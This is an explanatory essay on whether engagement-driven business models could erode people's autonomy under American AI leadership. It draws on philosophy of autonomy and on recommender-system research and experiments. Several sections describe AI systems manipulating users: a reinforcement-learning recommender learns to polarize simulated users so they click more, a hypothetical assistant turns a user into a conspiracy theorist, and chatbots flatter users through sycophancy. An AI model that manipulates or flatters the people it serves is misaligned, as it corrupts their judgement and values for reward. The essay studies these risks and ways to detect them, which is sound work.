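# Market incentives in a US-led AI transition as a threat to human reflection and autonomy

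## What is the claim about markets and autonomy in an American-led AI transition?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The best-funded laboratories trying to build it are in the United States and China, and people who write about its arrival often ask which country will have the most capable systems, and most of the influence over their use, during the transition. The transition is called US-led or China-led depending on which country that is.

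The claim is that market incentives could interfere with people's ability to work out their own values, even if America leads the AI transition. American AI companies have to sell something, and commerce can change what people want through products that hold their attention, advertising and dependence. This is an objection to a common argument for preferring American leadership, which is that it would protect freedom of thought because American governments censor and punish dissent far less than the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) does.

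### The argument against slowing down

The objection responds to an argument against slowing American AI development. According to that argument, if America slows down, China will take the lead, and the CCP will then use AI to lock in its ideology, at home and perhaps abroad.

People mostly state this in passing. *What are the arguments that support China building AGI*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that nearly every discussion of a pause includes the argument that if we do not build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which could do most human mental work), China will, and that would be worse. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes the belief that American labs must win as accepted wisdom in the West, though it cites no survey. *China Derangement Syndrome* collects versions from prominent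 people. The investor Marc Andreessen wants America to win so that a "much darker Chinese vision" does not displace its way of life. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warns of a future in which authoritarian governments use AI "to cement and expand their power".

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the company that makes the Claude models, gives a fuller case for the middle step. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, which has limited their reach. AI could remove that limit by doing the watching. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. However, it proposes tighter controls on chip exports and on distillation, in which one lab trains its model on the output of a rival's. It thinks America could hold a lead of 12 to 24 months with these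 measures. Anthropic also worries that a neck-and-neck race would push firms to release models without prudent safety work, so a reader could accept its picture of China and still want to use part of the lead to slow down and take more care.

Some critics dispute that American restraint would give China the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets it first, but argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they would help or hurt America. The LessWrong post argues that China is too far behind in chips to win unless something unforeseen happens.

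Suppose both steps hold anyway. The conclusion still needs a comparison, because fear of a Chinese lead is a reason to hurry only if an American lead would leave people freer in the respect that makes the Chinese one frightening. The objection is about this comparison. (Which leader would be preferable overall is a wider dispute, which *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI* and *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* take up.)

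### The objection in premises

Written out, the objection has four premises:

1. Firms earn money from people's attention and from their dependence on a product.
2. More capable AI serves that aim better than earlier technology did.
3. The values that people acquire in this way may not be ones they would endorse.
4. Those values may last.

If all four are true, an American lead could take away some of the freedom that its defenders expect it to protect, even without censorship or policing.

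The business practice behind the opening premise is engagement optimization, choosing what a system shows or says in order to increase use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits. The most familiar tool for this is the recommender system, software that selects and ranks items for each user, as in a social media feed. A newer one is companion AI, a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, whether or not the company sold it for that purpose.

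More capable AI may be better at influencing people, for reasons that Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum gave in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), before today's chatbots existed. Constant data collection reveals where each person is easiest to sway. Digital interfaces can adapt to these weaknesses in real time. People who use a device every day also stop noticing it, and so stop noticing its influence on them. A conversational system could learn more about its user than a feed does, and it has more ways to respond. One of these is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

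The premise about endorsement is harder to pin down. An induced preference shift is a change in what a person wants that is caused by the system serving them. Many such shifts are harmless; a music service may lead someone to love jazz, for example. The objection depends on shifts that people would reject if they thought about them properly, so it requires an account of what thinking properly involves. The premise about duration relates to value lock-in, an event that greatly narrows the range of values that powerful actors might ever hold.

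The objection has a modest form and an ambitious one. The modest form is that an American lead carries a risk to people's values that the argument for racing leaves out. The ambitious form is that this risk is as grave or as lasting as Chinese ideological control, meaning a state's use of censorship, propaganda or rules for AI output to limit which political views people meet or hold. The ambitious form needs far more evidence. Even if it were true, it would only weaken one popular reason for hurrying. It would not show that America should slow down, since a slower America might keep the same business models.

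The objection also differs from a more familiar complaint about American power. The LessWrong post raises the concern that AI will help lock in an oligarchy, and that Washington already uses AI in ways its critics condemn in Beijing. That concern is about who holds wealth and force, and it could come true without anyone's values changing. Commerce could also deeply influence values in a country that shared its wealth fairly. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) comes closer to the subject. It describes a moral contest beneath the contest for power, over the character of a technology that will mediate more and more of human experience.

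### Autonomy

The idea of endorsing one's own desires goes back to a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. Suppose a student means to be asleep by eleven but is still watching short videos at one in the morning. She has a first-order desire to watch the next video, but she also wishes that this desire did not move her. Frankfurt calls a wish about which desire should govern one's actions a second-order volition. The student resembles his example of an unwilling addict, whose will is not free because, in the words of notes on the paper from Pomona College, it is "not the will that he wants to have". Frankfurt contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who has no second-order volitions. The student would be like a wanton in how she spends her evenings if she had never cared which desire she acted on.

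Gerald Dworkin, another philosopher, treated autonomy as a person's capacity to step back from her desires and then accept them or try to change them in light of her other values. She must do this herself, without other people tampering with her reflection. The student is autonomous in this sense if she can ask whether she wants to be someone who watches until one, and can delete the app if she decides she doesn't. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls Frankfurt's approach structural and Dworkin's procedural. Roughly, Frankfurt looks at how a person's desires fit together now, and Dworkin also looks at how she came to approve of them.

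The main difficulty arises if the student stops minding. After a year of this, she thinks of herself as a night person who likes videos and is content with that, so her first-order and second-order desires now agree. But the year of watching may have produced the contentment as well as the habit. Klenk and Hancock (2019) describe the general problem in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, their reply to Susser and colleagues. Whenever someone endorses an action, one can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether the grounds for that endorsement were authentically hers, and so on in a regress, and manipulation can enter at any point. Adding a third-order desire does not end the regress, because the same question applies to that desire.

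Frankfurt revised his account several times in response. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he appealed first to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". The appeal to satisfaction stops the regress, but it also counts the contented student as autonomous. A product that fitted her perfectly would leave her with no restlessness, so satisfaction is a poor test for the kind of influence the objection describes.

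Looking at the history of an endorsement avoids this, but it requires a way to tell which histories are bad. Influence alone doesn't make a history bad, since the student's parents, school and friends influenced her too. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody creates values from nothing. Autonomy requires only the capacity to assess them critically, which manipulation and social conditioning can interfere with.

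A workable definition of autonomy, then, is living by desires and beliefs that one would endorse after considering them and how one came to have them. The student has kept her autonomy if she would still stand by her habit after learning how the feed picks her videos and what the past year has done to her evenings. She need not actually reflect on this, and Susser and colleagues also allow the reflection to be hypothetical, because hardly anyone examines each choice. They count emotions and convictions as part of it. The definition does not resolve the regress, because the feed has helped form the person doing the considering. But researchers can gather relevant evidence by observing what people choose once they understand how a product works, or after some weeks away from it.

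### Manipulation

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from two open forms of influence, persuasion and coercion. Persuasion offers a person reasons to weigh, while coercion narrows her options until the only sensible one is the one the coercer wants. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. A friend who reminds the student about tomorrow's exam is persuading her, and a parent who confiscates her phone is coercing her. A company is manipulating her if it times its most tempting notification for the hour when she is most susceptible and conceals that it does so.

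In their view, an influence can be manipulative even when it is well intended. A nutrition label is not manipulative, because it prompts people to slow down and think, but a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level plausibly is, because the arrangement works outside people's awareness. They accept that such an influence may be justified, but hold that it still does harm. The harm lies in how the person decides rather than in the outcome, since she may act towards ends she has not chosen, or for reasons that are not really hers. If they are right, a firm could not fully answer the charge of manipulation by showing that its users are better off.

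Two parts of the definition, intention and covertness, don't fit AI products well. A recommender system trained to increase viewing time might exploit a user's loneliness even though no engineer intended it to. Many people know that companies design feeds to hold their attention and keep scrolling anyway, so the influence isn't covert for them. Klenk and Hancock also question whether manipulation has to be covert. A broader definition is more useful for this subject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

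Klenk and Hancock's larger complaint is that manipulation does not necessarily reduce autonomy. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps people shake off social expectations by reminding them of their goals and prompting them to reconsider their motives. Cordula, a keen user, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses all of it. She seems autonomous, yet the app seems to have taken over too much of her life, so they conclude that a person can be manipulated and autonomous at once. The example does not settle much, in part because Breakthrough works openly and at Cordula's request, so Susser and colleagues could deny that it manipulates her. But Klenk and Hancock also say that anyone who thinks online technology reduces autonomy has to test this empirically, and that demand is fair whatever one makes of the example. The objection about American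 AI should not rely too heavily on the word "manipulation" in any case, because dependence or distraction might keep people from examining their values without anyone tricking them.

### The long reflection

Reflection means examining and revising one's values, individually or collectively. The philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), discuss a civilization-wide version called the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe and then work out, perhaps over a very long time, what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible.

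The case for waiting starts with the likelihood that people today are wrong about some moral questions, as earlier generations were when they confidently accepted slavery and other practices that most people now find monstrous. If the future is very long, even centuries of delay would matter little compared with building that future around a mistake. Waiting also keeps open choices that a premature, irreversible step would rule out. But somebody would have to restrain the people who would rather not wait. MacAskill treats the long reflection as an ideal and suggests a looser aim, a world that keeps exploring different moral views so that better ones have a chance to prevail.

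This is why the objection matters to people who care about the very long run. Commercial influence could leave too few people wanting to take part in the long reflection, so it might never begin, even if no books were banned and no critics jailed. That obstacle would be harder to see than government censorship.

### Control by pleasure and control by fear

The worry is older than AI. In October 1949 Aldous Huxley, who had published *Brave New World* 17 years earlier, wrote to George Orwell about the newly published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the letter, reprinted in Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world*, Huxley doubts that rule by "the boot-on-the-face" can last indefinitely. He expects rulers to discover that conditioning infants and hypnotizing adults with the help of drugs are more efficient than clubs and prisons, and that they can satisfy their lust for power by "suggesting people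 into loving their servitude". In an introduction to *Brave New World*, the novelist Margaret Atwood calls Huxley's society a "different and softer form of totalitarianism".

Postman (1985), in *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, used the contrast between Orwell and Huxley to criticize American television. Orwell feared a society that banned books and controlled people through pain. Huxley feared one that controlled them through pleasure, where nobody would want to read. Postman thought America had watched for the first danger and fallen into the second. He argued that television presents every subject as entertainment, including news, politics and religion, and he attributed this to broadcasters following the tendencies of their medium rather than to a conspiracy. He even saw censorship as a kind of compliment to the public, since a tyrant who censors must believe that people know and care about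 the difference between serious talk and amusement.

Postman's contrast omits much of what the objection needs. He writes that Huxley's vision requires no Big Brother, but Huxley's letter to Orwell describes a ruling oligarchy that wants power and chooses gentler ways to keep it. In the commercial case, nobody has to want to rule; a firm seeks revenue and may change its customers' values as a by-product. Postman comes closer to this, but he mainly blames the form of television, which sent every household the same programme and could not adjust to individual viewers. A government can also use both pleasure and fear rather than choosing between them. And pleasure alone does not show that people have lost autonomy, since they endorse many of their pleasures however long they think about them. Neither the letter nor Postman's contrast explains how a company could keep profiting from a habit its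 customers regret when a rival might offer them something they would rather have.

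## How can a company profit from choices its users would not endorse?

An economist might answer that it mostly can't. If people keep choosing a product, they presumably prefer it to the alternatives, and a company that made them worse off would lose them to a rival. Economists call preferences inferred from people's choices revealed preferences. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) credit the idea to a 1938 article by Paul Samuelson and contrast it with stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

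There are good reasons to infer what people want from what they choose. People misreport what they want, and the wording of a question can sway their answers, whereas a choice usually requires giving something up. Relying on choices also means that nobody has to decide what is good for somebody else. The inference is fairly safe when a person knows what she is getting, decides deliberately and can choose the option she would like best. For example, someone who has bought the same coffee every week for years, from a shelf of twenty, probably likes it.

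Online platforms apply the same reasoning to clicks and viewing time, because they have vast amounts of that data and very little on how satisfied their users are. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or he may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and will now eat the second one too. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been a safer guess.

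### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues model the chips example mathematically. They treat a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts only to the item on the screen and a deliberating self that looks ahead. They count the deliberating self's preferences as the user's actual ones.

The student who watches videos past her bedtime has a deliberating self that decides whether to open the app. An average video is worth v to this self, and watching one means giving up W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing, which here is sleeping. After each video, she still has an appetite for more with probability q. Otherwise, further videos are worth nothing to her, and if she had only this self, she would close the app.

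But the impulsive self acts faster. Each video has a probability p of appealing to it, in which case the user watches the next one without considering whether to leave. Her deliberating self decides only when the video doesn't appeal to the impulsive one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

Her session therefore has two phases. She watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average before she is done, and gains v − W from each. She then watches another p/(1 − p) on average because the impulsive self keeps going, and each of these costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the phases together gives:

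- videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. If the feed never hooks her (p = 0), she watches two videos and gains 4. If p is 0.75, she watches those two and then three more that she doesn't want, which reduces her gain to 1. She watches five videos instead of two, but by her own deliberate judgement she is worse off.

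She still opens the app, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. If the company sells one advertisement per video, it now sells five per session instead of two. It earns two and a half times as much per session, even though the session is worth only a quarter as much to her. A company can therefore profit from choices its users regret by making its product worse than it could have been, as long as using it is still better than having no product.

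This works only up to a point. At p = 0.8 the student watches six videos and gains nothing, and above that her deliberating self stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can vary, the feed that maximizes use leaves the user with exactly zero benefit. A company that kept increasing moreishness would see sessions grow steadily longer until the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users announcing that they are deleting their accounts.

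These results are for a platform that wants its users to be happy. It can see how long a session lasts but not what the session was worth to the user, so it assumes that longer is better and makes the same choice as a company that cares only about advertising. Better motives alone would not fix the problem. Experiments that measure only session length wouldn't either, because sessions can lengthen when a feed gets better or when it just gets harder to stop using.

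In the model, more use can benefit the student. If moreish videos are also somewhat better, so that v equals 3 + p, her benefit rises at first and peaks at about 4.2 when p is 0.29. The feed that maximizes use has a p of 0.85 and again leaves her with no benefit. A platform can also lengthen sessions without making videos more moreish, by taking longer to give people what they came for, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

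Kleinberg and colleagues also show when the economist is right. In their model, maximizing use comes close to maximizing benefit when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If every video is worth 3 and p never exceeds 0.05, the student loses at most about 0.16 per session, roughly a twentieth of one video's value. Revealed preference is therefore a reasonable guide to some products and a bad guide to others, and a company has to find out which kind it sells.

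A company could test whether users endorse the time they spend on its app. It could ask people how long they want to spend and compare the answer with how long they stay; the student would say two videos but watch five. It could insert a break into the feed to give people a chance to deliberate, and count how many leave right away. Or it could check whether a change that lengthens sessions also makes people open the app less often.

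Giving users more control over what comes next does not reliably solve the problem. If a page shows five thumbnails and each has an independent one-in-five chance of tempting the user's impulsive self, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues find that a platform maximizing use will tend to show more options than is best for the user, although they also construct a case where the reverse is true.

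The model includes only one platform. A competitor offering the p = 0 feed would give the student 4 per session instead of 1, and since her deliberating self decides which app to open, she ought to switch. She might not if she misjudges what a session is worth to her, but Kleinberg and colleagues assume that she estimates it correctly. They also raise the possibility that a video from a friend starts a session her deliberating self never chose. So moreishness alone doesn't explain why competition would fail to correct the problem.

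### How a system can gain by changing what people want

The student's tastes are fixed in the two-selves model. If tastes can change, a company can also profit by shifting them towards whatever it can most easily supply.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) presents a very simple model of how recommendations change a person's tastes. It represents her tastes and each item as arrows, and she likes an item more the closer its direction is to hers. Whenever she sees something she already likes a little, her arrow turns towards it. Suppose her liking for an item starts at 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and each viewing has a modest effect (a step size of 0.1 in the paper's equation). Her liking rises to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.995 after thirty.

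Earning high ratings is then almost trivial, because the recommender can pick any item the user doesn't actively dislike and show it until she loves it. Dean and Morgenstern's equation leaves out boredom, though they cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar content. They give the recommender a different goal, which is to keep a person's tastes roughly where they started. Their method does this by mixing content, provided the catalogue is varied enough.

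A more capable system could plan such changes. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward over a whole sequence of steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set out how this applies to a media feed:

- The state is the system's record of how the user has responded so far, for instance her clicks on each category of article in the past hour and the past day.
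- An action is the item, or set of items, that the system recommends next.
- The reward is a number based on her response, usually clicks or likes.

This list does not include the user's real interests. Two students may have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she follows politics and the other because his friends were in the photographs. The system has identical records of them, but they will respond differently to an article about federal politics. Interests affect clicks, and what people read can affect their interests, so a recommendation can lead to a higher reward later by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans call it user tampering when a system exploits this. By their test, the system tampers if it would have recommended something else in a world where its recommendations could not alter anyone's interests.

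Kasirzadeh and Evans built a small simulation to see whether an algorithm would learn to do this. The algorithm makes 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user begins with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on either of the others. They added a rule, loosely based on research into polarization, that seeing articles from the opposing side makes a user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75 per cent.

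The algorithm learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it tested what the user liked. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and left centrists alone because it couldn't change their preferences. The same pattern appeared with users who were not included in its training.

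Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user gets about 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing one would, so showing her seven loses about 2 clicks. If those seven articles push her to the ceiling, the last 15 recommendations gain about 5 clicks, for a rough net gain of 3.

The simulation is weaker evidence than this suggests. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into the simulated users, so the result shows only that an algorithm can find such an effect, not that real people have it. A crude strategy that recommended at random for the first third of the sequence, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because their algorithm kept learning to tamper even though a safer strategy was available. But it also means that a company in this setting could have forbidden tampering without losing much reward.

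Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to catch such effects before a company releases a new recommender. They train a model on past records of what a platform showed people and what they chose. The model uses a user's history to estimate her current preferences, and from those it predicts what she would pick from the next list. To forecast how the new recommender would change her preferences, they simulate repeated use. The recommender offers a list, the model predicts her choice, they add that choice to her history, and the cycle repeats.

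The forecast does not show which shifts are bad. The 2022 paper names two benchmarks that seem fairly safe, rather than defining bad shifts. The first is the user's initial preferences. The second is the preferences she would develop if the recommender showed her items at random, through what Carroll and colleagues call natural shifts. The penalized recommender has to choose items she would value under both benchmarks and her current preferences.

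They also tested this on simulated users. They made users with certain tastes more predictable than others, so that a recommender could increase engagement by herding users towards those tastes. An ordinary long-horizon recommender did this. It scored 7.49 for engagement, but its recommendations were worth −0.08 when judged by its users' initial preferences. With the penalty, that value rose to 6.21 and engagement fell to 5.28. A recommender that considered only the next click also herded users, though less strongly.

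Limiting induced shifts reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. In a more realistic version, where they trained the recommender on users simulated by their forecasting model, the loss was about 14 per cent. Either loss would matter to a company that depends on advertising, so the company might not use such a method even if it works.

All of this work uses models and simulations without human participants, and in two of the simulations the researchers built in an incentive to manipulate. The simulations show that an algorithm can learn a manipulative strategy without anyone intending it, but they can't show how much manipulation happens in practice. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in real use. Field experiments on real feeds can provide evidence about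 this.

### Which self should the system serve?

It is hard for a company to optimize for what someone really wants if its product can change what she wants. She then has several sets of preferences, and the change may be good according to some and bad according to others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, a reward function is a numerical summary of how a person evaluates what the AI does, and the AI's own actions can replace one such function with another.

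In the main example, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He currently never wants to see them and would rate the first at −100. Once converted, he would always want them, rate each at +100 and be pleased that the system had converted him. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them would therefore convert him, because the total is −100 after the first theory, zero after the second and positive from the third onward.

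Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose evaluation counts, and each of them goes wrong somewhere.

| Which preferences count | Where this fails |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system converts Bob, because his later ratings outweigh his first one. |
| Those the person ends up with | Bob's original objection counts for nothing, so converting him pays even sooner. |
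| Those the person started with | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system works to keep him one. |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on the path they were already on. |
| Those of each moment, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing. |
| Those of the present moment, ignoring the future | The system serves clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later. |
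| One set that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to pick it. |
| All the sets the person might come to have, so that the system acts only if each prefers this to inaction | Often only inaction passes. |

Serving a person's starting preferences to guard against manipulation has another weakness, because the person may come to hate what they first wanted. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that served that ambition would push him to become a poet. He would then hate the life, and the assistant would keep encouraging him because he had once wanted it.

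Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow campaigns of influence and makes others unprofitable, but it also leaves out the long-term harm of clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues think that existing training methods already determine whose preferences count, though nobody chose the methods for that purpose. A recommender that maximizes clicks over time resembles the first row of the table, and a language model trained on people's ratings of its finished replies resembles the second.

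Their result is less bleak than eight failures out of eight may suggest, because they look for a rule that works in every case. A rule that fails for the poet can still be a sensible way to run a video app. They also point out that people help each other acceptably without having solved this problem. But the result does rule out a purely technical definition of harmless influence. A definition of autonomy based on what someone would endorse on reflection belongs in the seventh row, because it privileges the judgement of a reflective self, and someone has to say what that self would think.

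### Who decides which choices are authentic?

Kleinberg and colleagues openly take the deliberating self's side, and a critic can call this paternalistic and ask why anybody should. The student's plan to be asleep by eleven may come from her parents' nagging or from an article about productive people, and the videos may be the one part of her day that she enjoys. Her impulsive self is also her, and it does most of the enjoying. If she tells a survey that she would like to watch less, she may only be saying what she thinks a serious person ought to say. In that case, her viewing is better evidence of what she wants than the regret she reports.

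The critic can also argue that if officials or engineers may overrule people's choices because those people would choose differently after proper thought, they can overrule almost any taste, and will tend to favour their own. They would be more likely to discourage soap operas than operas, for example. This is a particular problem for an objection meant to defend freedom of thought, because a government that decides which of its citizens' desires are authentic is doing something close to what people fear from the CCP. Someone might reasonably prefer to have a thousand companies compete for her attention than to have one authority decide what she truly wants.

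The formal work gives the critic some support. Carroll and colleagues observe in the 2024 paper that the mathematics of Bob's case could equally describe welcome influence. Suppose Bob is a recluse who dreads company, and an assistant coaxes him into seeing people, which he is then glad he did. Calling this case a rescue and the original one manipulation depends on a judgement about friendship and conspiracy theories, and people disagree about such judgements.

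One reply is that declining to judge is not neutral. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that whoever chooses a recommender also implicitly chooses how it will affect its users. In the student's case, a company decided which of her selves her feed would serve, and it did so with its revenue in mind. I think this reply is correct, but it shows only that someone already holds this power. It gives no reason to trust a regulator with it instead.

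A better reply would not leave the decision to outsiders. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender should learn people's meta-preferences, which are close to what Frankfurt described as wants about one's own wants. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms but wishes she enjoyed them, because she feels she is missing out, has a reason to welcome a nudge toward liking them.

 

On this view, the natural-shifts benchmark in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper is too broad, because it penalizes a feed for leading someone to a taste she is glad to have acquired. Ashton and Franklin would instead have the system ask users for consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content.

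This works well for the student at the start, when she still minded. We can see that the feed is failing her without deciding for her whether sleep matters more than videos. It also at least partly answers the suspicion that her regret is insincere. If she sets a limit in the morning and keeps it when the app offers to lift it, she has given something up to act on her regret, which then deserves to be taken as seriously as any other choice.

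The reply is much weaker once the student no longer minds. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could aim to change people's meta-preferences and then legitimately satisfy the new ones. They say nobody knows how easy this would be, and they maintain that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. That stability would slow the change without preventing it, and years of daily use would allow plenty of time for it.

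Meta-preferences, like other preferences, can conflict across time. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman named Alice who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Her first instruction was a preference about her preferences, and so, arguably, is her decision to cancel it. The assistant can't resolve the conflict by asking what she really wants, because it would still have to decide whether to listen to the earlier Alice or the later one.

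A company could ask people how they want their tastes to develop before they have used a product much, record their answers, and design its system to follow that record. This would protect the student from a feed that gradually changes her tastes in its favor. It would also bind her to views she held when she was younger and knew less, so she would need some way to revise the record, preferably when she wasn't using the app.

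The charge of paternalism is therefore stronger against some remedies than others. A ban on a type of feed overrides everyone who would choose it on reflection. If the student can dismiss a break, or sets her own limit and can change it the next day, no one else has to know which of her selves is the authentic one.

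## What have recommender systems done to people's choices and beliefs?

Researchers have run experiments with real users of Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter). They usually assign people at random to different versions of a feed, wait for a week or several months, and compare the groups. A common baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, without trying to predict what will hold her attention.

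Most of the effects are small. Researchers often report them in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 would move them to about the 69th.

### Do feeds show people what they say they want?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled these together and asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

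Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. In Twitter's own earlier experiments, people spent more time on the platform when tweets were ranked by engagement. So, at least for political tweets, a ranking that increased use gave people less of what they said they wanted.

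Tweets in the algorithmic feed also expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 among political ones. The algorithmic feed's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Users' decisions about whom to follow can't fully explain these differences, because the chronological feed already reflected those decisions.

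These results partly fit the model of an impulsive self and a deliberating self, since people engaged with political material they didn't ask for. They also partly support the economist who trusts revealed preferences, because across all subjects the engagement-based feed did slightly better than no ranking. A quick yes or no about a tweet is only weak evidence of what someone would want after thinking about it.

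Milli and colleagues also ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, picking the ten that each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. The resulting feed was happier and less angry, and it contained fewer tweets from the other side of politics. It had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards her opponents as before.

This suggests that a feed based on people's stated wishes might not encourage reflection, because people may ask for one that rarely challenges them. However, Milli and colleagues had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of those for engagement. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell considerably without the feed becoming more one-sided.

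On TikTok, it is harder to separate what people choose from what the algorithm supplies, because the main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 experiments, run over 27 weeks, that showed automated accounts either Democratic or Republican videos and then recorded what TikTok recommended. Across more than 280,000 recommendations, the two kinds of account received systematically different amounts of partisan content. Automated accounts have no opinions to change, so the experiments don't show how these recommendations affect people.

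Milli and colleagues recount studies which found that people often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites. Critics had often claimed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to these channels, but many of the viewers may already have been looking for such videos.

### Do people use these products more than they would choose to?

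Two experiments suggest that many people use social media more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to cut down on social media for a limited time. Participants' use stayed lower after the payments ended, as one would expect if it had been partly a habit. The economists also let people limit their own future screen time, which substantially reduced their use. People without self-control problems would have little reason to set such limits.

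In the other experiment, economists paid people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 American midterm elections. Many used it less once they were free to return, which suggests that the break had changed their view of it. But both experiments are several years old, and they don't show how much of their current time on short videos people regret.

Newer experiments have tested the effect of the ranking itself. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 82 per cent of those who switched to the algorithm used X at least as much as before, compared with 77 per cent of those who stayed. The algorithm seems to increase use, but most people kept up their use without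 it.

The largest of the newer experiments changed what the ranking favoured. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a preprint, altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of thousands of Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. Their sample had 9,386 people, including a control group that kept the ordinary feeds. The others had a browser extension that applied one of five new rankings:

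- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did this and also moved down insults, moral outrage and attacks on people's identities.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes, for example a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.
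- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics.

If each platform had already been using the ranking that kept people longest, any of these changes should have reduced the time people spent there. On average, time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. These differences are tiny, and the extension worked only on computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Still, the increase on X is a reason to doubt that its ranking kept people as long as it could have. A company might sometimes be able to make its feed less divisive without losing business.

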